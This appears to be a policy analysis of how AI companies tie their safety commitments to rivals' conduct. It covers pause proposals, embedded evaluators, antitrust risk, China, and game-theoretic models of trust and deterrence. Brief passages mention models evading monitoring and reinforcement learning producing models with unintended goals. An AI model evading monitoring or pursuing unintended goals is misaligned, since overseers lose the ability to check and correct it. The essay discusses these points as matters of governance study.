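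Publishing the scores is a concession because it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki acknowledged this in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. This is a concern because, in the 2013 race model, companies in a close race can become less careful when they know one another's capabilities. Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, however. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

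Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's essay and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarises these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

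Companies could also cheat easily by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. This is the opposite of the usual cheating on AI tests, which makes a model look better than it is. An outside evaluator would have to check both the model's score and how the company trained it.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make AI development more dangerous even if every company obeyed it.

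Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions address the objections fairly well, but they make the limit harder to apply, because a company near it could argue about how to weigh four measures, two of which would be hard even for an insider to estimate.

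OpenAI had not suggested where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Pachocki had proposed that companies develop common tests and check one another's safety claims. Rivals cannot rely on the proposal until the companies settle these points.

The proposal is also in some tension with OpenAI's own policy. Stanciuc reports that Altman told the Dreamforce conference that no company's safety should depend on what its rivals do, and that Pachocki has taken the same position. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones.

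### What an evaluator inside a company can see

Embedded evaluators could make a conditional pause much more credible. Because they work inside a company week after week, they can see whether staff follow the written safety rules, whether a large training run is under way and whether managers overrule people who raise concerns. An auditor who visits once a year mainly sees what the company has prepared.

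Evaluators with employee-like access may still not see everything, since companies that take security seriously also restrict what employees can see. At Anthropic, even staff who need the model weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval. Evaluators may also be unable to publish everything they find. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. Rivals then have to trust the evaluators as well as the company.

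Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers, but a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. This is one reason he now wants a law requiring every frontier company to have embedded evaluators.

Computers elsewhere are harder to watch. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips for three months to train its next model, and evaluators can see all its chips except 25,000 that it secretly rents through another firm. The hidden chips could do the same training in a year. Evaluators could therefore vouch with some confidence for a six-month pause, but not for a two-year pause.

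Evaluators cannot confirm that a company has stopped until someone defines what counts as stopping. Anthropic's delay applies to one pretraining run, while OpenAI's August delay covered reinforcement learning for some models and the start of its largest run. In either case, an evaluator could truthfully report that the company was keeping its word even though its research continued.

How accurate the evaluators must be depends on how many companies are involved. With one rival, as in the assurance game above, a company should be careful if the rival is more than 2/3 likely to be careful too. Suppose the company thinks the chance is 50 percent, and that evaluators never accuse an honest company but miss half of all violations. Out of 100 such rivals, the 50 honest ones would get a clean report, and so would 25 of the 50 cheats. A clean report therefore raises the probability that a rival is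 honest to 50/75, or exactly 2/3, so the evaluators must catch more than half of all violations to justify caution.

If four such rivals all have to be honest, each must be at least 90 percent likely to be honest after a clean report. Evaluators would then have to catch about 89 percent of violations and work inside all four companies. The requirement might be lower in practice, because a company that expects evaluators to catch it has less reason to cheat.

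### Why an agreement to pause could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering any justification. The standard examples include agreements to limit output, and companies that agree to pause are agreeing not to develop and release products.

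A court might apply the rule of reason to a pause and still reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts applying the Act assume that competition is good for the public, so companies cannot easily argue that their industry is too dangerous for it. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them.

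The danger depends on the form of the pause. Felstead discusses several versions of the scheme that *Coordinated Pausing* describes, in which the other developers stop work on similar models when one discovers a dangerous capability.

| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because the companies have agreed on nothing |
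| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back its rivals' products |
| The companies formally agree with one another to pause | Much greater, and possibly illegal per se |
| A statute requires developers to stop at certain thresholds | The problem largely disappears |

Anthropic's June offer belongs close to the first row. A company that announces what it would do if others paused has not made an agreement with them, so the announcement alone should not violate Section 1. The risk grows when competitors reply. If OpenAI publicly accepted the offer on stated terms and both companies stopped training in the same week, a court might infer that they had an agreement.

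An invitation to coordinate can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a call with investors to explain how it would end a price war with its only rival. Anthropic's offer has a public purpose and is much vaguer, with no dates or products, so it seems unlikely to lead to a similar case. A more specific offer would carry more risk.

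To reassure a rival, a promise needs precise terms, a duty to notify others, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that a potentially illegal agreement exists. In Kaplan's account of OpenAI's proposal, each company adopts common limits "individually", which seems closer to the first row of the table. Companies that negotiate the limits together first would lose some of the protection of acting individually. Agreeing only on how to measure models probably carries less legal risk than agreeing on when to stop.

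Companies may give up on a mutual slowdown long before a court rules on it. They could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damage they caused. Customers could bring class actions, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government does not.

The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters wanted joint work on AI safety protected. The guidelines could describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason, but they would be only a partial solution because private plaintiffs and the states could still sue.

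Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though in June it seemed the least likely in the near term. A company is not conspiring with anyone if it stops because the law requires it to. Amodei's November outline would move in this direction by letting the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A statute would also provide much of the missing assurance, because each company would know that its American rivals faced the same penalties.

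### Whether the companies are serving themselves

The companies that made these offers had much to gain from public trust. An offer that takes effect only if everyone else accepts it can win a company credit for caution while it continues as before. Fortune noted that Anthropic called for an industry-wide option to pause just as it was preparing to go public. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* mocks the June essay as the sort of warning that makes readers want to subscribe to Claude.

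Companies would also set many of the rules for themselves. The Accord is voluntary, and under Pachocki's proposal companies would agree on the limits and check one another. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because a few firms already dominate much of the industry and could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. The criticism that companies would set their own rules applies less to Amodei's proposed law. Under it, government agencies or evaluators they license would test models, states could pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Lifland expects many problems with giving the government power to block models, but supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

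A pause might also protect whoever is ahead, depending on how the companies design it. Suppose A's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, B's scores 90, and both improve by 10 points every six months. If both stop for six months, A is still 10 points ahead when they resume. If they instead agree not to go above 105, A reaches the limit after three months and B after nine, so A loses its lead. A halt that starts on a fixed date therefore preserves a lead that a limit on capability would let other companies close. This makes OpenAI's proposal harder to criticise for protecting a lead than a simple freeze would be, at least among companies that can afford to reach the limit.

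Others object that the companies are offering far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, but Amodei's first essay seemed to him to propose slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström revised that figure to 85.

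In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the strategy behind the offers. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate.

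### The problem of China

Anthropic's June conditions require labs in more than one country to stop. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the July statement, wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". A purely American pause would let foreign companies catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the June proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race cannot slow down.

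Amodei believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and wants to preserve that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Lifland thinks the lead is much too short, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies should resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

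The disagreement is mostly about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a year or two, the United States might have a large enough lead to slow down on its own. If it takes ten years, an agreement with China is necessary, even if verification is difficult.

China would also have to want the agreement. In the 2013 model, a team that knows it is behind gains little from a safety agreement if it considers its rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster. A freeze would keep Chinese companies in second place, so they would probably prefer a limit on capability, which would let them catch up. But such a limit would mean giving up the lead that Amodei wants to protect with export controls. The American and Chinese governments have so far taken a much smaller step, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

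## How the clauses compare and what they do to rivals' incentives

Since 2018, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have written at least nine provisions that tie their own caution to what rivals do. In the table, "none" means the text contains nothing on the point.

| Clause | Direction | Trigger | Evidence required | If evidence is missing | Limit on the response | Announcement | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
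| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Raising | A careful project is close to AGI | None | Unclear | None: OpenAI stops competing | None | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Lowering | A reckless actor is about to cause a catastrophe | None | Restrictions stay | None, but Anthropic must consult governments | Public case, as far as possible | None |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Lowering | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None | Unclear, since a forecast may be enough | None | Admission of the overall risk | None |
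| Google, February 2025 | Lowering | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | None | Google may hold back | None | None | None |
| Google, since September 2025 | Lowering | Similar public models have few safeguards | None | Ordinary risk assessment | Google must still find the risk appropriate | None | New decision at each release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Lowering | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Safeguards stay | No meaningful rise in overall risk, and safeguards stronger than the rival's | Public acknowledgement | None |
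| Anthropic, 2026 (in the lead) | Raising | No competitor is close to a highly capable model | Clear evidence | Anthropic's judgement | Delay only while the lead lasts | None | Duty ends with the lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 (careful competitors) | Raising | Every close competitor has contained the risk | Strong evidence about each | Anthropic's judgement | Match or exceed their safety | None | None |
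| Anthropic, 2026 (general upleveling) | Raising | One competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Strong evidence | Anthropic's judgement | Significant effort, but not necessarily a delay | None | None |

The early analyses implied that a conditional promise needs a recognisable trigger, evidence that outsiders can check, caution when in doubt, a limited response and a way to return to cooperation. OpenAI's 2025 clause comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it includes no way to return to cooperation and doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to confirm the trigger.

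When evidence about competitors is missing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic has no clear duty to delay. A clause that lowers a developer's precautions should therefore be hard to trigger, and one that raises them should be fairly easy to trigger. For example, Anthropic could presume that a competitor is careful once an independent auditor has approved that competitor's safeguards.

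Rivals also can't easily predict how a company will judge them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Two companies could disagree about whether the same careless release justifies weaker safeguards.

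*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects to OpenAI's clause because it makes the company's risk tolerance depend on other companies. The paper argues that a company should decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate and derive its safeguards from that. This is sound advice for managing one company's risk, but a company that ignores its rivals also gives up any influence a conditional policy might have over them, and that influence could be considerable in some circumstances.

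### What a right to leave is worth

In the assurance game, a company that is careful while its rival rushes gets 0, and one that rushes alongside its rival gets 2. Suppose these payoffs build up evenly over a period, and a lowering clause lets the careful company start rushing partway through. If it needs a fraction f of the period to notice the rival and respond, it gets 2(1 − f) overall, and its trust threshold becomes 2f/(1 + 2f). A company that can respond quickly therefore needs little trust to start being careful.

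A quick response also makes rushing less attractive to the rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that rushes alone gets 5. If the other company starts rushing too after a fraction f of the period, the first company gets 5f + 2(1 − f). This is less than the 4 from cooperating only if f is below 2/3.

| When the careful company responds | Its payoff if the rival rushes | Its trust threshold in the assurance game | Rival's payoff from rushing in the prisoner's dilemma |
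|---|---|---|---|
| After a quarter of the period | 1.5 | 33% | 2.75 |
| Halfway through | 1 | 50% | 3.5 |
| After three quarters | 0.5 | 60% | 4.25 |
| Never | 0 | 67% | 5 |

The effect is greatest if both companies have such a clause and each is sure the other will use it. If both would respond halfway through, the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma become 4 each if both take care, 2 each if both rush, and 3.5 for the one that rushes and 1 for the one that takes care if they differ. The trust threshold is then (2 − 1) / [(4 − 3.5) + (2 − 1)], or 2/3. The two lowering clauses turn a game in which trust is useless into an assurance game. This is a better defence of such clauses than the usual one, that the company's own models would add little risk.

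However, the response deters a rival only if the rival expects it, and none of the five lowering clauses obliges a company to respond. If a company would respond halfway through with probability q, a rival that rushes expects a payoff of 3.5q + 5(1 − q), which is less than 4 only if q is above 2/3. No company appears to have announced that it was using a lowering clause, so rivals have no record to judge by.

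Rivals might also doubt that the company would want to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two countries. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. A country that catches the other cheating should restart its own programme, because 1 is better than 0.6. But this assumes that a race between two countries carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 20 percent if only one advances. If the chance in a two-country race were 60 percent, racing would be worth only 0.4, and the country would do better to keep waiting. A company's threat to join a race is therefore less believable the more dangerous it thinks the race would be.

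Some rivals won't mind if the company responds. Suppose a rival's payoff when both companies rush is 3.5 instead of 2, perhaps because it thinks the dangers are exaggerated. The company must then respond within the first third of the period to deter it. If the payoff is 4 or more, no response is fast enough. The careless developers described in lowering clauses are likely to be rivals of this kind.

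### Noticing in time

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may rush for months before anyone outside can tell. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how long this delay can be before cooperation breaks down. In their model, two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm's models get ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

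If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is high enough, they can, even if each learns of the other's progress very late. In between, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. They can sustain a safe pace there if each expects any departure from it to start a permanent race, but only if they discover departures soon enough.

Under the paper's formula, with the profit figures from one of its illustrations and a constant risk whenever models are ahead of safety knowledge, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 on the paper's measure of risk. At 0.75, firms can sustain a safe pace only if a secret sprint would raise the cheating firm's profits by no more than about 30 percent before its rival's response took effect. At 0.9, the limit rises to about 84 percent, because the sprint is more likely to end in disaster. The threat to match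 a rival therefore matters most in the middle range, because below it the threat doesn't work and above it a profit-seeking firm has enough reason to hold back anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies should be more open about their internal capabilities. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability can make a close race more dangerous, but each team in that model chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. When companies can change course, a sprint is less worthwhile if rivals learn of it early. Openness about capabilities is therefore more useful when companies have agreed on how to respond to what they learn.

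A company may itself be late to notice that its development has accelerated. Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's share-sale filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Its rivals would presumably find out even later.

The time a leader has to respond to cheating can also shrink during a pause. In Gan's model, the countries keep adding chips while they hold their models' capabilities fixed, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power and makes faster progress. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The gap between their models is the same in each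 case, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader has.

In the same example, a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time is enough to deter it, because cheating unnoticed is only somewhat better than cooperating. But as the available time shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to maintain that chance. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs. Gan's players are countries, but the same thing could happen to companies that keep buying chips during a pause. Companies may also have less time, since the leading ones are close together. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start.

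A clause with a fixed response time therefore gives less assurance the longer a pause lasts. An annual compliance review, like the one in Anthropic's policy, would be too slow to reassure a close rival even at the start of a pause.

### Misreading a careful rival

Moving quickly also means acting on weaker evidence, so a company may retaliate against a rival that has done nothing wrong. According to the theory of repeated games, companies can't avoid this entirely when they see each other's conduct imperfectly. A company that excuses every bad report deters nobody, so companies have to respond to some reports that are probably false.

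Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma every quarter. An auditor detects half of all violations but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the quarters in which both companies are careful. After any alarm, both companies rush for an agreed time and then start again. If they rush for one quarter, careful companies average 3.90 a quarter, but one that cheats at every opportunity averages 4, so the response is too weak to deter cheating. If they rush for two quarters, careful companies average 3.82 and the cheat averages 3.5. A permanent response would also deter patient companies from cheating, but the first false alarm, which would come after 20 quarters on average, would end their cooperation for good.

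The response should therefore last only long enough to deter cheating. For a lowering clause, an automatic expiry after two or three quarters would preserve most of the deterrence and greatly reduce the harm from misjudging a rival.

This model is too optimistic in treating each quarter as a fresh game, because a company can't recall model weights that it published during a rush, and a catastrophe would end the game altogether. The model also depends on the companies expecting to keep competing. Askell and colleagues thought AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which case threats to retaliate in later rounds would still deter. But a company that expects to pull permanently ahead next year has much less to fear from retaliation after that.

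### The comparison with price matching

A shop's promise to match any competitor's lower price sounds competitive, but it can keep prices high. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for $50, pay $30 for it and share 100 customers equally. Each makes a profit of $1,000. A shop that cut its price to $45 and won all the customers would make $1,500. But if both shops have promised to match any cut, the shop that cuts first wins no extra customers and makes only $750, so neither cuts its price.

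A lowering clause could work the same way. If rivals believe a company's promise to match them when they are careless, they may all stay careful, even though the promise sounds reckless.

However, the shop's customers monitor its competitors for it. They bring in a competitor's advertisement and demand the lower price, so the shop responds quickly and can't easily refuse. Nobody can bring OpenAI similar proof of a rival's confidential safeguards or insist that it respond. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which is good for the public but means it can only partly match a rival that has almost no safeguards.

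If a price-matching promise fails to deter a rival, shoppers get lower prices, but if a competitor-dependent safety clause fails, the public gets two careless AI developers instead of one. Companies would do better to threaten a careless rival with penalties that don't endanger anyone else, such as excluding it from joint safety research or from early access to new hardware. This would reduce the benefit of rushing alone without weakening any safeguards.

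### When one rival decides for everyone

When several companies have clauses that let them lower their safeguards in response to a rival, one careless company can trigger all of those clauses. Even if every company adopted OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the rival, the least careful company would still set the minimum for the rest.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar effect for weak legal minimums. In its model, one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. If the minimum is below the level of safety they would have reached without regulation, the first company may invest less in safety, until the product only just complies. A better-designed minimum can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because it commits each to do its part. The companies in the model are partners, so the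 result doesn't carry over directly to rivals, but it suggests that a low minimum can do harm even when nobody has to lower their safety to that level.

Raising clauses can have the opposite problem, since Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors lapses if even one close competitor fails to qualify. If four competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of qualifying, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. In the other 59 percent of cases, at least one is careless, which could be enough to trigger a lowering clause in another developer's framework.

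A clause could instead require only three of the four competitors to qualify. The table compares the two rules. Its last two columns show how often one competitor's conduct decides whether Anthropic's duty applies, given what the other three do.

| Chance that each competitor qualifies | All four qualify | At least three qualify | One competitor is decisive, if all four must qualify | One competitor is decisive, if three must qualify |
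|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 95% | 73% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% | 82% | 51% | 38% |
| 50% | 6% | 31% | 13% | 38% |

Requiring only most competitors to qualify, rather than all of them, always makes the duty more likely to apply, but it doesn't always give competitors a stronger reason to qualify. If the others are very likely to qualify, the unanimous rule gives each competitor a good reason to do so, because its failure alone could keep the duty from applying. If the others are less than 75 percent likely to qualify, each competitor's choice has more influence under the looser rule, which is therefore the better rule while trust is still low.

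These figures assume that Anthropic can tell which competitors qualify. If it gets strong evidence about only 70 percent of the careful ones, the chance that all four visibly qualify falls from 41 to about 10 percent, and the chance that at least three do falls from 82 to 41 percent. The figures also assume that competitors act independently, which isn't really true. A law that applied to all of them would tend to make them qualify or fail together, and if they always did, the chance that all four qualify would be 80 percent. Good regulation would make even a strict conditional promise more useful.

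Under the looser rule, Anthropic might have to delay while one careless competitor continued. The delay would still be worthwhile if each developer adds its own share of the danger, but it would be a large sacrifice for little gain if a single careless developer could ruin the benefit of everyone else's caution. Anthropic could limit the sacrifice by promising a delay of, say, two months if most competitors qualify and a longer one only if all do.

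International treaties involve the same choice. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, will take effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it, which has not happened. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it took effect in less than a year. Its much weaker requirements also helped. An AI clause could similarly count competitors by their share of the computing power used for frontier models, so that a small developer couldn't release everyone else from their promises.

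### Pledges that take effect together

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others make it. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, charges backers only if a project reaches its funding goal.

Suppose two companies in the prisoner's dilemma can sign a binding contract to be careful, which takes effect only if both sign. If both sign, each gets 4. Otherwise, both rush as before and get 2. Signing can't leave a company worse off, so it can sign without trusting its rival.

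Even so, both companies may refuse to sign if each expects the other to refuse, because signing alone gains a company nothing. A small reward for signing a contract that fails would solve this. If the reward were worth 0.1, a company would get 2.1 by signing alone and 2 by refusing, so it would do better to sign whatever it expected its rival to do. A government could provide the reward by giving signatories preference when it buys AI services.

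Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if others verifiably did the same resembles an assurance contract, but companies have nothing to sign yet and don't know how many of them must join. Its commitment to match careful competitors resembles one less, because it takes effect after competitors have acted, so a company still has to go first.

Companies could avoid that by making their promises conditional on one another's promises. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) summarises work by Kalai and colleagues on such commitments. Anthropic, for example, could promise to apply a particular safeguard if OpenAI's policy commits OpenAI to apply it whenever Anthropic does. If OpenAI published the matching promise, both duties would begin at once. According to the paper, the parties have to reveal their commitments to each other, which may be impractical. AI companies already publish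 their frameworks, so their problems would be vague wording and later changes. Anthropic's policy, for instance, lets the company publish a new version on the day that version takes effect, so OpenAI could lose the assurance without notice.

The contract also has to bind the companies after they sign. Kickstarter collects the money once a project reaches its goal, but AI companies would keep control of their own computers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that signed and then secretly rushed would still get 5, so the contract would need inspectors and penalties. In an assurance game, the company would get only 3 by rushing, compared with 4 by keeping its word. The main problem in that game is getting both companies to start, which an assurance contract could largely solve.
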